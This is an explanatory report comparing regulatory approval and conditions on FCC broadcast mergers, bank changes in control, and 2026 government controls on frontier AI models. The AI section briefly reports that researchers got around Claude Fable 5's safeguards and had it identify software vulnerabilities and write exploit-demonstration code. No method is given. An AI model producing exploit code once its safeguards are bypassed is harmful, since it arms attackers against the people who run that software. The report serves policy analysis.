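The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), the order that allowed Nexstar to buy another large television group, describes the steps of a review. The staff first check that the deal complies with the Communications Act, other statutes and the agency's own rules. They then look for harms to the public interest, partly through an analysis of competition that draws on antitrust principles but is somewhat broader than the Justice Department's. If they find no harms, or if conditions or voluntary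 commitments would resolve them, they consider the benefits. The applicants must prove the benefits by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). A benefit counts only if it results from the deal, can be verified, and is likely to reach consumers.

The staff also review the buyer's citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. In the Nexstar case, nobody questioned these qualifications, so the staff did not reexamine them. Foreign investors need separate permission to hold more than 25 percent of a broadcaster's parent company. Manfredi (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger Foreign Investment* that the FCC gave this permission in September 2026.

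An opponent who petitions to deny a deal must show a sufficient stake in the outcome and support it with a sworn statement. In the Nexstar case, four of the six state cable associations that filed a joint petition did not supply sworn statements, so the staff treated them as informal objectors. The staff did the same with Newsmax, a news channel that feared Nexstar would use its stations to favor its own channel, NewsNation. The staff may consider an informal objection, but the objector does not become a party to the case.

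The FCC informally aims to finish large reviews within 180 days, but it can pause the count. If it misses the target, the deal still cannot close until the agency approves it. The Nexstar review took 108 days from the date the FCC accepted the applications.

If the FCC can't find that a transfer of radio licenses serves the public interest, even with conditions, it must send the application to a hearing. A "substantial and material question of fact" also requires a hearing. The hearing requirement does not apply to section 214 applications.

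An order for a hearing often has the same effect as a refusal, because hearings can take a year or more and the buyer's financing or the purchase agreement may expire first. The satellite companies EchoStar and DIRECTV abandoned their merger in 2002 after the FCC sent it to a hearing. In 2018, Tribune Media ended its sale to the broadcaster Sinclair within a month of a similar order, in which the FCC questioned whether Sinclair had been honest about who would control some of the stations it proposed to sell.

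An earlier deal to buy TEGNA failed. In February 2023, the FCC's staff ordered a hearing on whether the company's sale to Standard General, an investment firm, would raise the fees that cable and satellite companies pay to carry TEGNA's stations and whether it would reduce local jobs. The parties abandoned the deal in May, when their financing expired. Standard General later brought a $136 million racial discrimination claim against the FCC, but a district court rejected it. *Soo Kim Fails In FCC Discrimination Claim Appeal* (Jacobson, 2026) reports that in August 2026, the D.C. Circuit declined to reexamine that decision.

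Opponents of Nexstar's purchase made similar arguments about fees and jobs. This time the staff found no question that required a hearing, and said the FCC should address general concerns about carriage fees through industry-wide rules. The two buyers were different, but Nexstar already owned many stations, which would normally raise more concern about fees. The contrast suggests that much depends on who runs the agency.

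### Comcast buys NBCUniversal

Comcast, the largest American cable company, announced in December 2009 that it would buy control of NBCUniversal, which owned the NBC network, cable channels and a film studio. Comcast offered a list of public commitments at the start and added to them in negotiations with the FCC. The agency approved the deal by four votes to one in January 2011, almost a year after the application.

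The main concern was that Comcast could use NBCUniversal's programs to weaken its competitors. The FCC therefore required Comcast to make them available to rival distributors, including online video services, and to accept arbitration if the parties could not agree on terms. Comcast also had to give up its say in the management of Hulu, a streaming service that NBCUniversal partly owned. Other conditions, less closely related to the purchase, required Comcast to sell broadband without a television package for $49.95 a month and to offer low-income families a connection for $9.95.

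Most of the conditions lasted seven years. Comcast had to report on its compliance every year, but the FCC also depended on complaints from companies the conditions were supposed to protect. One condition required Comcast to include independent news channels wherever it grouped news channels. The financial news company Bloomberg complained in June 2011 that Comcast had left its channel out of such groups. Comcast disputed what counted as a group. FCC staff largely sided with Bloomberg in May 2012, and the commissioners upheld that decision in September 2013, when more than two and a half of the seven years had passed.

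The FCC also investigated whether Comcast had done enough to market the standalone broadband plan. In a 2012 settlement, Comcast paid $800,000 and agreed to offer the plan for an extra year. The extension was probably the more useful remedy, because it gave customers back some of the time they had lost.

The remaining conditions expired in January 2018. Comcast still owned both the cable network and the programs, so it still had an incentive to disadvantage competitors. The company kept the discount for low-income families, which had become a well-known part of its public image, but the FCC could no longer require it.

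### Charter's conditions in court

In May 2016, the FCC allowed the cable company Charter to buy Time Warner Cable and a smaller company, Bright House, on several conditions. For seven years, Charter could not cap its broadband customers' data use, charge them by the amount they used, or charge online video companies to connect to its network. It also had to extend fast broadband to two million more homes within five years and offer a discounted service to low-income households. The FCC required an independent monitor to help check that Charter complied.

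The FCC originally required Charter to build half of the new connections in areas that another company already served, to create competition. In 2017, before the conditions expired, the FCC dropped that requirement under a new chairman but kept the total of two million homes.

Several Charter customers and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that opposes much regulation, challenged the conditions in court. They argued that the conditions had raised customers' bills and that the FCC had no power to impose them. The D.C. Circuit struck down the ban on charging online video companies and the requirement to offer discounted service in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. FCC* (2020). It held that the customers had no standing to challenge the other conditions.

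The case did not settle how far the FCC's power goes, because the agency argued only that the challengers had no right to sue and did not defend the conditions on the merits. A condition's survival can therefore depend on whether a later commission is willing to defend it. Charter asked to end the remaining seven-year conditions two years early but withdrew the request in January 2021, and the conditions expired in May 2023.

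New York's utility regulator approved the same merger on its own conditions and enforced them more aggressively. In 2018, it said Charter had missed its targets for extending broadband, revoked the approval and ordered the company to leave the state. Charter settled the next year, agreeing to a new construction schedule and $12 million for further expansion. The regulator may never have intended to force millions of customers to switch providers, but the threat gave it a stronger bargaining position than a fine would have.

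### Skydance buys Paramount

In October 2024, Donald Trump sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in that year's presidential election. Skydance, a film company, had already applied to buy CBS's parent, Paramount. In January 2025, after Trump returned to office, the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, reopened a complaint about the same interview. Paramount agreed in July to pay $16 million to settle the lawsuit. The FCC approved the sale about three weeks later, by two votes to one. Carr had said the lawsuit played no part in the review.

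Skydance promised to have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs and to ensure that the company's programming reflected a range of viewpoints. It also promised to employ an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias at CBS. In September 2025, Paramount appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organization, to the role.

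The ombudsman reports to Paramount's president, so the company monitors its own compliance. The FCC would also struggle to judge whether CBS had shown enough viewpoints without reviewing its journalism, which the First Amendment and the Communications Act restrict. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the deal, objected that the promises gave the government influence over newsroom decisions. A vague promise can still affect a broadcaster that expects to need the FCC's approval again.

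### Nexstar buys TEGNA

Nexstar agreed to buy TEGNA for $6.2 billion in August 2025. At the time, Nexstar operated 201 stations and TEGNA had 64. Together they would reach 54.5 percent of the national audience under the FCC's method of counting, over the 39 percent limit. Nexstar asked the agency to waive this limit, and to waive its local ownership rule in 23 markets.

The FCC's staff approved the deal on March 19, 2026, after Nexstar made several promises. Virginia Business reports the two-year deadline for selling stations, and the other terms come from the FCC's order.

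| What Nexstar promised | Duration or deadline |
|---|---|
| Sell six stations, each in a different market | Within two years |
| Increase the total amount of local programming in the markets where it acquires stations | At least two years after closing |
| Extend expiring contracts with cable and satellite companies at existing rates | Until November 30, 2026 |
| End news cooperation agreements with the national networks | As each agreement expires |
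| Have no DEI programs and change practices such as hiring and training | No end date in the order |

Nexstar submitted these promises in two letters dated March 19, the day of the approval, so opponents had no real opportunity to comment on them.

The staff accepted the promises on programming and rates as "enforceable commitments" and made their approval "subject to Nexstar's commitments" generally. They declined to add conditions that opponents had proposed, such as an agreement giving one cable company remedies it could use if Nexstar broke its word. The order's final clauses, which give it legal effect, do not require reports or name a monitor.

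The programming promise would be hard to enforce in any particular city because it applies to the total across all the markets. Nexstar could cut local programs in one place if it added enough elsewhere. The staff relied partly on Nexstar's record after it bought Tribune in 2019. According to the company, its stations' local news grew by more than 28,000 hours a year over the next five years, or about 12.5 percent. That is some evidence that a large merger need not reduce the amount of news, but the figure is self-reported and does not measure how much of the news was original. Opponents had argued that stations with the same owner would share stories and staff.

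Gomez (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, called the promises "mere window dressing" and pointed to Nexstar's recent newsroom layoffs. She said the rate extension would protect some customers only until after the midterm elections in November 2026, while any increase in fees would last much longer. The extension expired less than nine months after the approval, so companies whose contracts run out after that got no protection from it.

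Carr defended the deal in an FCC press release (2026). He argued that local stations needed to be larger to compete with the national networks, and that the agency could waive the 39 percent limit because the limit was its own rule. Gomez replied that Congress had set the limit by statute in 2004. She also said that the staff had no authority to decide such a new question without a vote of the commissioners.

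### Closing before anyone can appeal

A group of states led by California filed an antitrust suit less than 24 hours before the approval. Nexstar closed the purchase within hours of receiving approval, according to *Appeals court sets date for hearing over Nexstar-TEGNA injunction* (Keys, 2026). The states said Nexstar had rushed to get ahead of their case.

Opponents also challenged the FCC's decision in court, but the law requires them to ask the full Commission to review a staff decision before they can appeal it. The Desk's *Nexstar, FCC ask D.C. court to toss legal challenge over TEGNA acquisition* (2026) describes the dispute as whether a staff approval can be final enough to close a deal but not for a court to review. The D.C. Circuit (2026) dismissed the appeals on July 9 because the commissioners had not yet acted, but left the opponents free to ask for emergency relief again if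 circumstances changed.

A serious weakness in the procedure is that the staff can approve a deal immediately, and the commissioners can then delay judicial review by not acting on the request before them. Like the NRC, the FCC can still reverse an approval after the deal closes, but separating two companies becomes harder once they have combined their staff and contracts.

The antitrust case had more effect. On April 17, a federal judge in California ordered Nexstar to keep TEGNA separate while the case continued, so Nexstar could own the stations but not run them as part of its own business. Nexstar then put three of its officials on TEGNA's board without telling the court. Law360's *Nexstar Execs Can't Be On Tegna Board, Judge Clarifies* reported that the judge criticized the companies for this and ruled that Nexstar personnel could not serve as TEGNA directors.

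An appeals court heard Nexstar's challenge to the order on November 17 (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). Even if Nexstar wins, the companies may have to remain partly separate, because Nexstar had asked the judges to narrow the order, which would still apply in 31 local markets, according to a court filing published by the FCC. The trial is due to begin in early July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*.

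### Are the promises really voluntary?

Critics have objected to the FCC's merger conditions for decades. In 1999, Harold Furchtgott-Roth, a Republican commissioner, objected to the long list of conditions on the merger of the telephone companies SBC and Ameritech. He did not accept that a company's promises were voluntary when it needed the agency's permission to close its deal.

The legal scholar Christopher Yoo made a more detailed case in a 2014 article on Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal. He argued that the FCC had obtained concessions unrelated to the merger, on subjects it should have handled through general rules, which apply to every company in an industry and are open to public comment before they take effect. Yoo also pointed out that companies are unlikely to sue over conditions they have agreed to, so courts rarely review those conditions. Charter's customers did get two conditions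 struck down, but only after four years, and the FCC did not defend the conditions.

The FCC argues that conditions prevent harms a deal would otherwise cause, or ensure that the public receives the benefits the companies have claimed. This is a good defense of some conditions. Comcast gained a new reason to withhold programs from online rivals when it bought NBCUniversal, and the access conditions addressed that problem. Nexstar's promise to sell six stations also responds to a problem its purchase created. The argument is much weaker for cheap broadband or hiring policies, which the FCC could have wanted from any company, with or without a merger. Companies can also refuse conditions and ask for a decision without them, but that right has limited value when the agency can order a hearing that outlasts the buyer's financing.

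Administrations of both parties have used this leverage. During its review, Comcast promised to carry new independent channels, most of them with minority owners. Under Carr, companies have instead promised to end DEI programs. Verizon made that promise in May 2025, and the FCC approved its purchase of another telephone company, Frontier, the next day.

Promises about news coverage are more troubling, because the license gives the government leverage over what the public hears about the government itself. In September 2025, while its purchase of TEGNA was pending, Nexstar took the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's program off its ABC stations hours after Carr had criticized Kimmel and suggested that broadcasters could face consequences. Nexstar denied that the FCC had influenced its decision. There may have been no bargain, but a company waiting for a discretionary approval has an obvious reason to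 avoid offending the person in charge.

Buyers continue to make promises about newsrooms. *FCC OKs New Cumulus Owners; Berner Pledges Newsroom Stability* (Coats, 2026) reported that the chief executive of the radio company Cumulus pledged to keep newsroom staffing stable for two years as the FCC approved the company's new owners in August. The agency has also given itself more room to negotiate by repealing the 39 percent limit on national audience reach (FCC, 2026). It published the repeal in November and will now decide case by case whether to approve television deals that the limit would have prohibited.

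## How bank regulators screen new owners under the Change in Bank Control Act

When someone buys a controlling stake in a bank, the bank remains the same legal person. It keeps its charter and deposit insurance, and any regulatory orders against it stay in force. The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 (12 U.S.C. § 1817(j)) is therefore about the buyer. The NRC's and FCC's rules also cover direct transfers, but in banking, separate laws with their own approval procedures govern mergers and sales of a bank's deposits to another bank.

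Before 1978, a company needed the Federal Reserve's approval to buy a bank, but a person buying in their own name did not. *Acquisition of Control of a State Member Bank, Bank Holding Company* (Greenlee and Knestout, 2018) attributes this difference to a belief that companies needed closer regulation because they can own a bank in perpetuity. From 1964, a bank's president had to report a change in control promptly, but regulators had no power to review the new owner. Congress passed the Act because it wanted to close that gap and was worried about foreigners investing in American banks.

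Three agencies administer the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978. The Federal Reserve reviews buyers of bank holding companies and of state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System, the FDIC reviews buyers of other state-chartered banks, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) reviews buyers of national banks. A company that would control a bank generally needs the Federal Reserve's approval under the Bank Holding Company Act instead, so the 1978 Act mainly covers individuals, families, groups of investors, and the companies that law does not cover.

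### Who controls a bank

The Act's threshold of 25 percent of any class of voting shares is easy to apply. To decide whether a smaller holder has the power to direct a bank's management or policies, the agencies rely mostly on a presumption. The Federal Reserve's version is in Regulation Y, under *Transactions requiring prior notice* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Reserve presumes that a buyer with 10 percent of a class of voting shares has control if the bank or its parent has shares registered with the federal securities regulator, which usually means that many people own them, or if nobody else holds a larger percentage of that class.

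The buyer can try to rebut the presumption in writing or at an informal conference. If the Federal Reserve agrees that the purchase will not result in control, the buyer doesn't have to file a notice.

These percentages are cruder but more predictable than the six factors the FCC uses to find de facto control. Under Regulation Y, a buyer who stays below 10 percent never has to file, however much influence that stake may bring in practice. The FDIC's wider rule also requires notice from anyone who acquires the power to direct a bank's management by means other than shares.

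Any numerical threshold gives buyers a reason to split a purchase into smaller pieces, and the rules on "acting in concert" are the main defense against this. People act in concert if they knowingly work toward a common goal of acquiring control, even without an express agreement. The regulator adds their shares together and treats them as one buyer. It presumes that some people are acting in concert, including close relatives, companies under common control, and people who have agreed on how to vote the shares. They can rebut this presumption too.

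The agencies also treat some other investments as purchases of shares. The FDIC presumes that someone who buys options, warrants or convertible securities has acquired the voting shares they could become. Someone who buys a defaulted loan secured by a bank's shares counts as buying the shares, because the buyer could seize them.

### Holders at 9, 12 and 26 percent

Suppose a bank supervised by the Federal Reserve has a single class of shares. On the same day, Ames buys 9 percent of them, Boyd buys 12 percent and Cole buys 26 percent. Small shareholders own the rest. Whether each buyer has to file depends on which buyers are acting together and whether the shares are registered.

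| Buyer or group | Combined stake | If the shares are unregistered | If the shares are registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames alone | 9% | No notice | No notice |
| Boyd alone | 12% | No notice, because Cole holds more | Notice or rebuttal |
| Cole alone | 26% | Notice | Notice |
| Ames and Boyd together | 21% | No notice, because Cole holds more | Notice or rebuttal |
| Ames and Cole together | 35% | Joint notice | Joint notice |

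If Ames and Boyd are brother and sister, the Federal Reserve presumes that they are acting in concert. If the bank's shares are unregistered, they could still buy another 3 percent between them without filing. Buying 4 percent would bring their combined stake to 25 percent, and they would have to file even though Cole still held more.

Ames and Boyd could also come to control the bank without buying anything, if Cole sold most of his shares to scattered buyers and left them as the largest holders. The OCC's *Change in Bank Control* (2023), a manual for buyers of national banks, gives a similar example in which a shareholder with 22 percent becomes the largest after someone else sells. Because the shareholder did nothing to cause the change, the OCC accepts a notice up to 90 days afterwards.

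In the last row of the table, Ames would not have to file for 9 percent on his own, but if he agrees with Cole on how to vote, he becomes part of a group that controls the bank. He then has to join the notice and go through the same background investigation.

### What the buyer must provide and what the agency must find

Under the Federal Reserve's 1979 policy statement *Change in Bank Control*, the 60-day notice must cover the buyer's business history over five years, any criminal convictions, assets and debts, and the source of the money for the purchase. The buyer must also disclose any plans to liquidate the bank, merge it, sell its assets or make another major change to its business or management. The buyer publishes an announcement in a local newspaper, and the public can comment.

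An agency can disapprove the purchase only on grounds in the statute:

- The purchase would create or further a monopoly, or would reduce competition without enough benefit to the community to outweigh the harm.
- The buyer's finances or the bank's future prospects might endanger the bank's stability or its depositors' interests.
- The competence, experience or integrity of the buyer, or of the managers the buyer proposes, makes the change contrary to the interests of depositors or the public.
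- The buyer has not supplied all the required information.
- The purchase would harm the federal deposit insurance fund.

The Federal Reserve judges a buyer's finances partly by what the buyer would owe after the purchase, because an owner who is short of money may make unreasonable demands on the bank. For integrity, the OCC lists many warning signs, such as a court judgment for fraud or having run a bank that later failed. These do not disqualify anyone automatically, since the buyer can submit evidence that the conduct has stopped or no longer matters.

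The deal can close if the agency does nothing, so the buyer, unlike a buyer of television stations, doesn't have to prove that the purchase would benefit anyone. To block the deal, the agency has to find a specific problem, explain it in writing, and be ready to defend its finding. A buyer who disagrees with an OCC disapproval has 10 days to ask for a hearing. An administrative judge presides and recommends a decision to the head of the OCC, and the buyer can take the final decision to court.

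The Federal Reserve accepted this limited role from the start. In the 1979 statement, it promised to disapprove purchases likely to have serious harmful effects, and otherwise to minimize delay and government regulation of private deals.

The 60-day deadline limits the agencies less than it appears to, because the 60 days do not begin until the notice is complete. When the OCC decides whether a notice is complete, it considers some questions of quality, such as whether the buyer's business plan deals adequately with capital and risk. It also checks whether the buyer has provided any written agreement that the OCC requested. An agency can therefore ask for a promise before the 60 days begin, when its silence does not yet help the buyer. If the buyer does not answer a request for information by the due date, the OCC may treat the notice as withdrawn.

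After a review, the OCC generally gives the buyer six months to close the deal. For a year after closing, the bank must report any change of chief executive or director within 10 days. If someone takes control without filing, the OCC can fine them or require them to sell the shares. It also tells late filers not to vote those shares until it has reviewed the purchase. Selling a block of shares is much easier than separating two merged companies, so an order to undo the deal is a more credible threat in banking than in television.

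### Changes to the bank's business

If a buyer plans to change a national bank's lines of business or sell all of its assets, the OCC generally requires the bank to file an application with a detailed business plan, separate from the buyer's change-in-control notice. The bank usually files this application after the OCC has decided not to object to the buyer, and the OCC gives no assurance that it will approve the plan. A buyer can therefore end up owning a bank that it isn't allowed to use as it intended. The OCC advises buyers to consider this risk before they go ahead, and it sometimes agrees to review both filings together.

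A regulator that judges a buyer on its plans needs a way to reconsider the buyer if those plans change, as they did when Holtec decided to run Palisades instead of dismantling it. Under this arrangement, bank regulators can do so through a separate application or a written promise.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

If a buyer's promise is a condition of the agency's decision or part of a written agreement with the agency, the agency can enforce it under section 1818 of Title 12 by issuing cease-and-desist orders, imposing fines or removing people from banking. It doesn't have to sue for breach of contract or show that anybody relied on the promise.

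The OCC infrequently imposes conditions on these decisions. It may do so, for example, when the buyer made a statement in the notice that bears on the bank's safety. The FDIC distinguishes standard from non-standard conditions, and its staff are supposed to get the buyer's written agreement to any non-standard condition before sending the decision for signature. This makes a later dispute less likely, although a buyer who needs the decision may not feel free to refuse.

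Foreign buyers can be beyond the reach of American courts, so the FDIC has them sign an additional agreement. In it, the buyer accepts the jurisdiction of US courts and agencies in banking matters and appoints someone in the United States to receive legal papers. A buyer who signs abroad must do so in front of an official at an American embassy or consulate.

The OCC will also generally accept that an investor holding between 10 and 25 percent of a bank's shares does not control the bank if the investor commits in writing to certain restrictions. The investor must stay off the board, though one representative may sit on it, and must limit contact with management to what is customary for a shareholder. The investor also gives management a proxy for any shares at or above the 10 percent level, which management must vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders vote theirs. The investor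 agrees in advance that breaking any of these commitments amounts to intentionally exercising control, so the OCC doesn't have to prove what influence the investor had over the bank.

### Farmington State Bank

Farmington State Bank served a town of about 150 people in eastern Washington and had $18.5 million in assets when it closed. In 2020, Jean Chalopin took control of it through a holding company called FBH. He was also the largest shareholder of a bank in the Bahamas that served the digital currency company Tether. In *Federal Reserve and Washington DFI Execute Enforcement Action with Moonstone Bank*, bankregblog describes the promises that regulators obtained from the bank and its new owners.

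The state's banking regulator reviewed the change in control in May 2020. For three years, the bank needed written approval to change its business plan or senior management, and it had to hold more capital than usual. FBH had to remain committed to the bank's existing customers and the local community. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco approved FBH as a bank holding company, on condition that it gave 30 days' notice before changing its own business plan. Chalopin personally promised to provide financial information about his Bahamian bank and not to borrow from Farmington.

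Farmington and FBH made their most important promises in 2021, when the bank joined the Federal Reserve System. They agreed to consult the Federal Reserve before changing the bank's business plan in any way. They also needed its approval before adopting a strategy focused on digital banking or digital assets.

In March 2022, Alameda Research, a sister company of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested $11.5 million, according to Banking Dive. By then the bank was becoming a technology business under the name Moonstone. Farmington signed a memorandum of understanding with another company that wanted to issue a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value against a currency. The bank would help design the computer systems and receive half of certain fees. The memorandum was not binding, but the bank took what the regulators called material steps to carry it out, without their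 approval.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. In January 2023, Farmington dropped the Moonstone name and announced that it would return to community banking. In May it agreed to sell its loans and deposits to the Bank of Eastern Oregon. In August the Federal Reserve (2023) announced a joint enforcement action with the state that barred Farmington and FBH from paying dividends or running down their cash while Farmington closed. Farmington shut on August 31, and the Federal Reserve (2024) ended the action the following February because it no longer functioned as a bank.

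Some news reports probably overstated the regulators' role by saying they had closed the bank. Farmington had agreed to the sale about three months before the announcement, and the order's requirements were all about winding down safely, though the regulators may have encouraged the sale in private. The case is also only partly about a change in control, because the order listed the promises from all three reviews but found a breach only of those the bank had made when it joined the Federal Reserve System.

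The case still shows how much depends on the wording of a promise. Farmington had agreed to consult the Federal Reserve before any change of plan, so the regulators could act on its preparations. If it had agreed only to get approval before launching a digital product, a non-binding memorandum might not have broken that promise. The deterrent effect looks weaker, because Farmington broke the promises within about a year of making them, and the public order came about ten months after the bank announced its stablecoin plans in a press release.

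### Index funds that promise to stay passive

The 10 percent presumption was awkward for managers of large index funds. These funds hold shares in whatever companies make up an index, so a manager's stake in a bank can pass 10 percent simply because more people put money into its funds. To avoid being reviewed as if they were taking over each bank, Vanguard and BlackRock have signed passivity agreements, in which they promise not to use their shares to run the banks.

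The FDIC's *Investor Passivity Agreement* (2024) with Vanguard took effect on December 27, 2024, replacing one from 2019. Vanguard and its funds can together hold up to 15 percent of a bank's voting shares without filing a notice, but any single fund must stay below 10 percent. They may not seek a board seat, propose directors, or try to influence the bank's decisions on matters such as lending, dividends, prices or staff. They also may not threaten to sell their shares to pressure the bank. They can still vote, and can talk to management to evaluate proposals.

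The newer agreement includes much more checking. Banking Dive reported that since 2019 asset managers had been able to self-certify that they were not influencing the choice of directors. Vanguard must now report every year on its large bank holdings and any departures from the agreement, and must keep minutes of its meetings with bank executives for seven years. It must also conduct an annual internal audit and hire an outside auditor every third year, starting in December 2027. The FDIC can enforce these requirements under section 1818, just as it can enforce a condition on a purchase.

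Either side can end the agreement with 120 days' notice, but the presumption of control would then apply again, and Vanguard would have to file notices, rebut the presumption or reduce its stakes. Deciding what counts as influence is a harder problem. A manager that holds 12 percent of a bank and asks its executives detailed questions about a proposal may affect their decision without breaking any listed rule.

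BlackRock resisted similar terms, arguing that it had already made binding commitments to the Federal Reserve, which supervises the banks' parent companies. The overlap comes from a limit on an exemption in the FDIC's rules. According to Vedder Price's *FDIC Withdraws Proposed Rules Related to Change in Bank Control Act*, an investor in a bank's parent generally does not have to notify the FDIC if the Federal Reserve reviews a notice under the Act. But the exemption does not apply if the Federal Reserve has accepted a promise of passivity instead of a notice.

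The dispute affected 39 community and regional banks, Retail Banker International reported. The FDIC first wanted BlackRock to sign by January 10, 2025, then moved the deadline to February 10. The two were still trying to settle their differences after that date, according to *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes* (Johnson and Brush, 2025).

By then the FDIC had new leadership, and on March 3 it withdrew a proposed rule that would have made more investors file with both agencies (Long, Naib and Behar, 2025, *FDIC Conducts Regulatory Review and Purge*). The FDIC said the rule would have led to duplicate notices and could have discouraged investment in the banks it supervises. The withdrawal left the exemption and the 10 percent presumption unchanged, and Regulation Y still contained the same presumption in August 2026. Vanguard's agreement has no expiry date. At the end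 of 2025, the Federal Reserve still had several long-pending cases involving asset managers, so it, too, had not fully settled how to treat these investors.

### Few refusals and many more withdrawals

The Federal Reserve publishes the results of all applications it receives from banks and their owners, including those for mergers, new branches and changes in control. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from its *Banking Applications Semiannual Report* (2025), and those for 2025 come from its *Bank Applications and M&A*.

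| All applications | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 952 | 868 | 664 | 751 | 886 |
| Withdrawn | 32 | 46 | 68 | 45 | 38 |
| Denied | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Median days to process | 37 | 37 | 34 | 41 | 35 |

Over the five years, the Federal Reserve denied three of 4,448 applications, and applicants withdrew 229. It does not publish separate figures for withdrawals and denials of changes in control, but it does for approvals. It approved 156 changes in control involving community banks (those with up to $10 billion in assets) in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

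Changes in control take longer than the typical application. In 2024, the average was 70 days for banks with less than $1 billion in assets and 76 days for those with $1 billion to $10 billion, with a median of 58 days in both groups. The Federal Reserve counts from the day an application arrives, so these figures include the time the buyer spent completing it. An average above 60 days therefore does not mean that the agency missed or extended its deadline.

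Regulators can turn buyers away without a formal denial, so the count of three denials in five years may understate how many they screen out. Federal Reserve staff tell applicants when they would not be able to recommend approval, and an applicant can then withdraw instead of waiting for a formal refusal. The FDIC may also offer a buyer the chance to withdraw before it objects. Both sides have reasons to prefer this, since the buyer avoids a public finding about its competence or honesty and the agency avoids a hearing.

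Withdrawals are a better guide to how selective the process is, though they need careful interpretation. Applicants withdrew 15 proposals in the second half of 2024, and nine of those raised issues under the statutory tests, such as the applicant's finances or management. If the Federal Reserve had refused all nine instead, it would have refused about 2 percent of the 422 proposals it dealt with in that period. That is still low, but higher than the official refusal rate of zero.

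Even this adjusted rate leaves out people who never filed because a lawyer told them they would fail, or because they did not want regulators to examine their finances. A low rate could mean that the law deters bad buyers or that the agencies are too lenient. To tell which, someone would have to follow banks after they changed hands and check whether they got into trouble more often than similar banks that kept their owners. The approvals also include buyers who had to accept conditions, and some who later broke them. Farmington's application to join the Federal Reserve System was one of the approvals in 2021.

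## Whether frontier AI has anything like a license in 2026

Unlike nuclear operators, broadcasters and banks, frontier AI developers do not need a license under any federal statute before they train or release a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report their largest training runs and share safety test results, but they did not have to wait for a response. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State laws such as New York's disclosure law require developers to publish or file information, but not to seek approval.

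In June 2026, the federal government forced two of the most capable models offline for 18 days and asked another company to delay the general release of a third. Critics call this a de facto licensing system. If they are right, the government may already have something like a license, and it could attach conditions to it for a new owner.

### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered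 model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners.

The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also provides that this part does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so a developer can stay out of the framework without violating the order.

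The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore can't check what participating developers agree to, or whether the terms cover a change of owner.

### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. The requirement covered access by any foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export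 Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. The two assessments are hard to compare because Anthropic did the testing itself and Commerce's letter gave no details of the security concern.

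The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Answering a foreigner's prompt may also not "release" the model, because the user never sees its weights, the numerical values it learns in training. Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on June 23, but Commerce lifted them a week later, so a court may never rule on the question.

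In a letter of June 18, members of Congress had also questioned whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

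Commerce first relaxed the controls on June 26, when it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to named organizations without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. His letter recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with officials on standards and procedures for releasing its present and later models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Commerce kept the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

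### The case that this is already licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. In its view, the government's steps together created a license, though no single step did.

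Its best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, which went only to a small group of partners on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still restricted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad release. Lutnick also used the language of approval, writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

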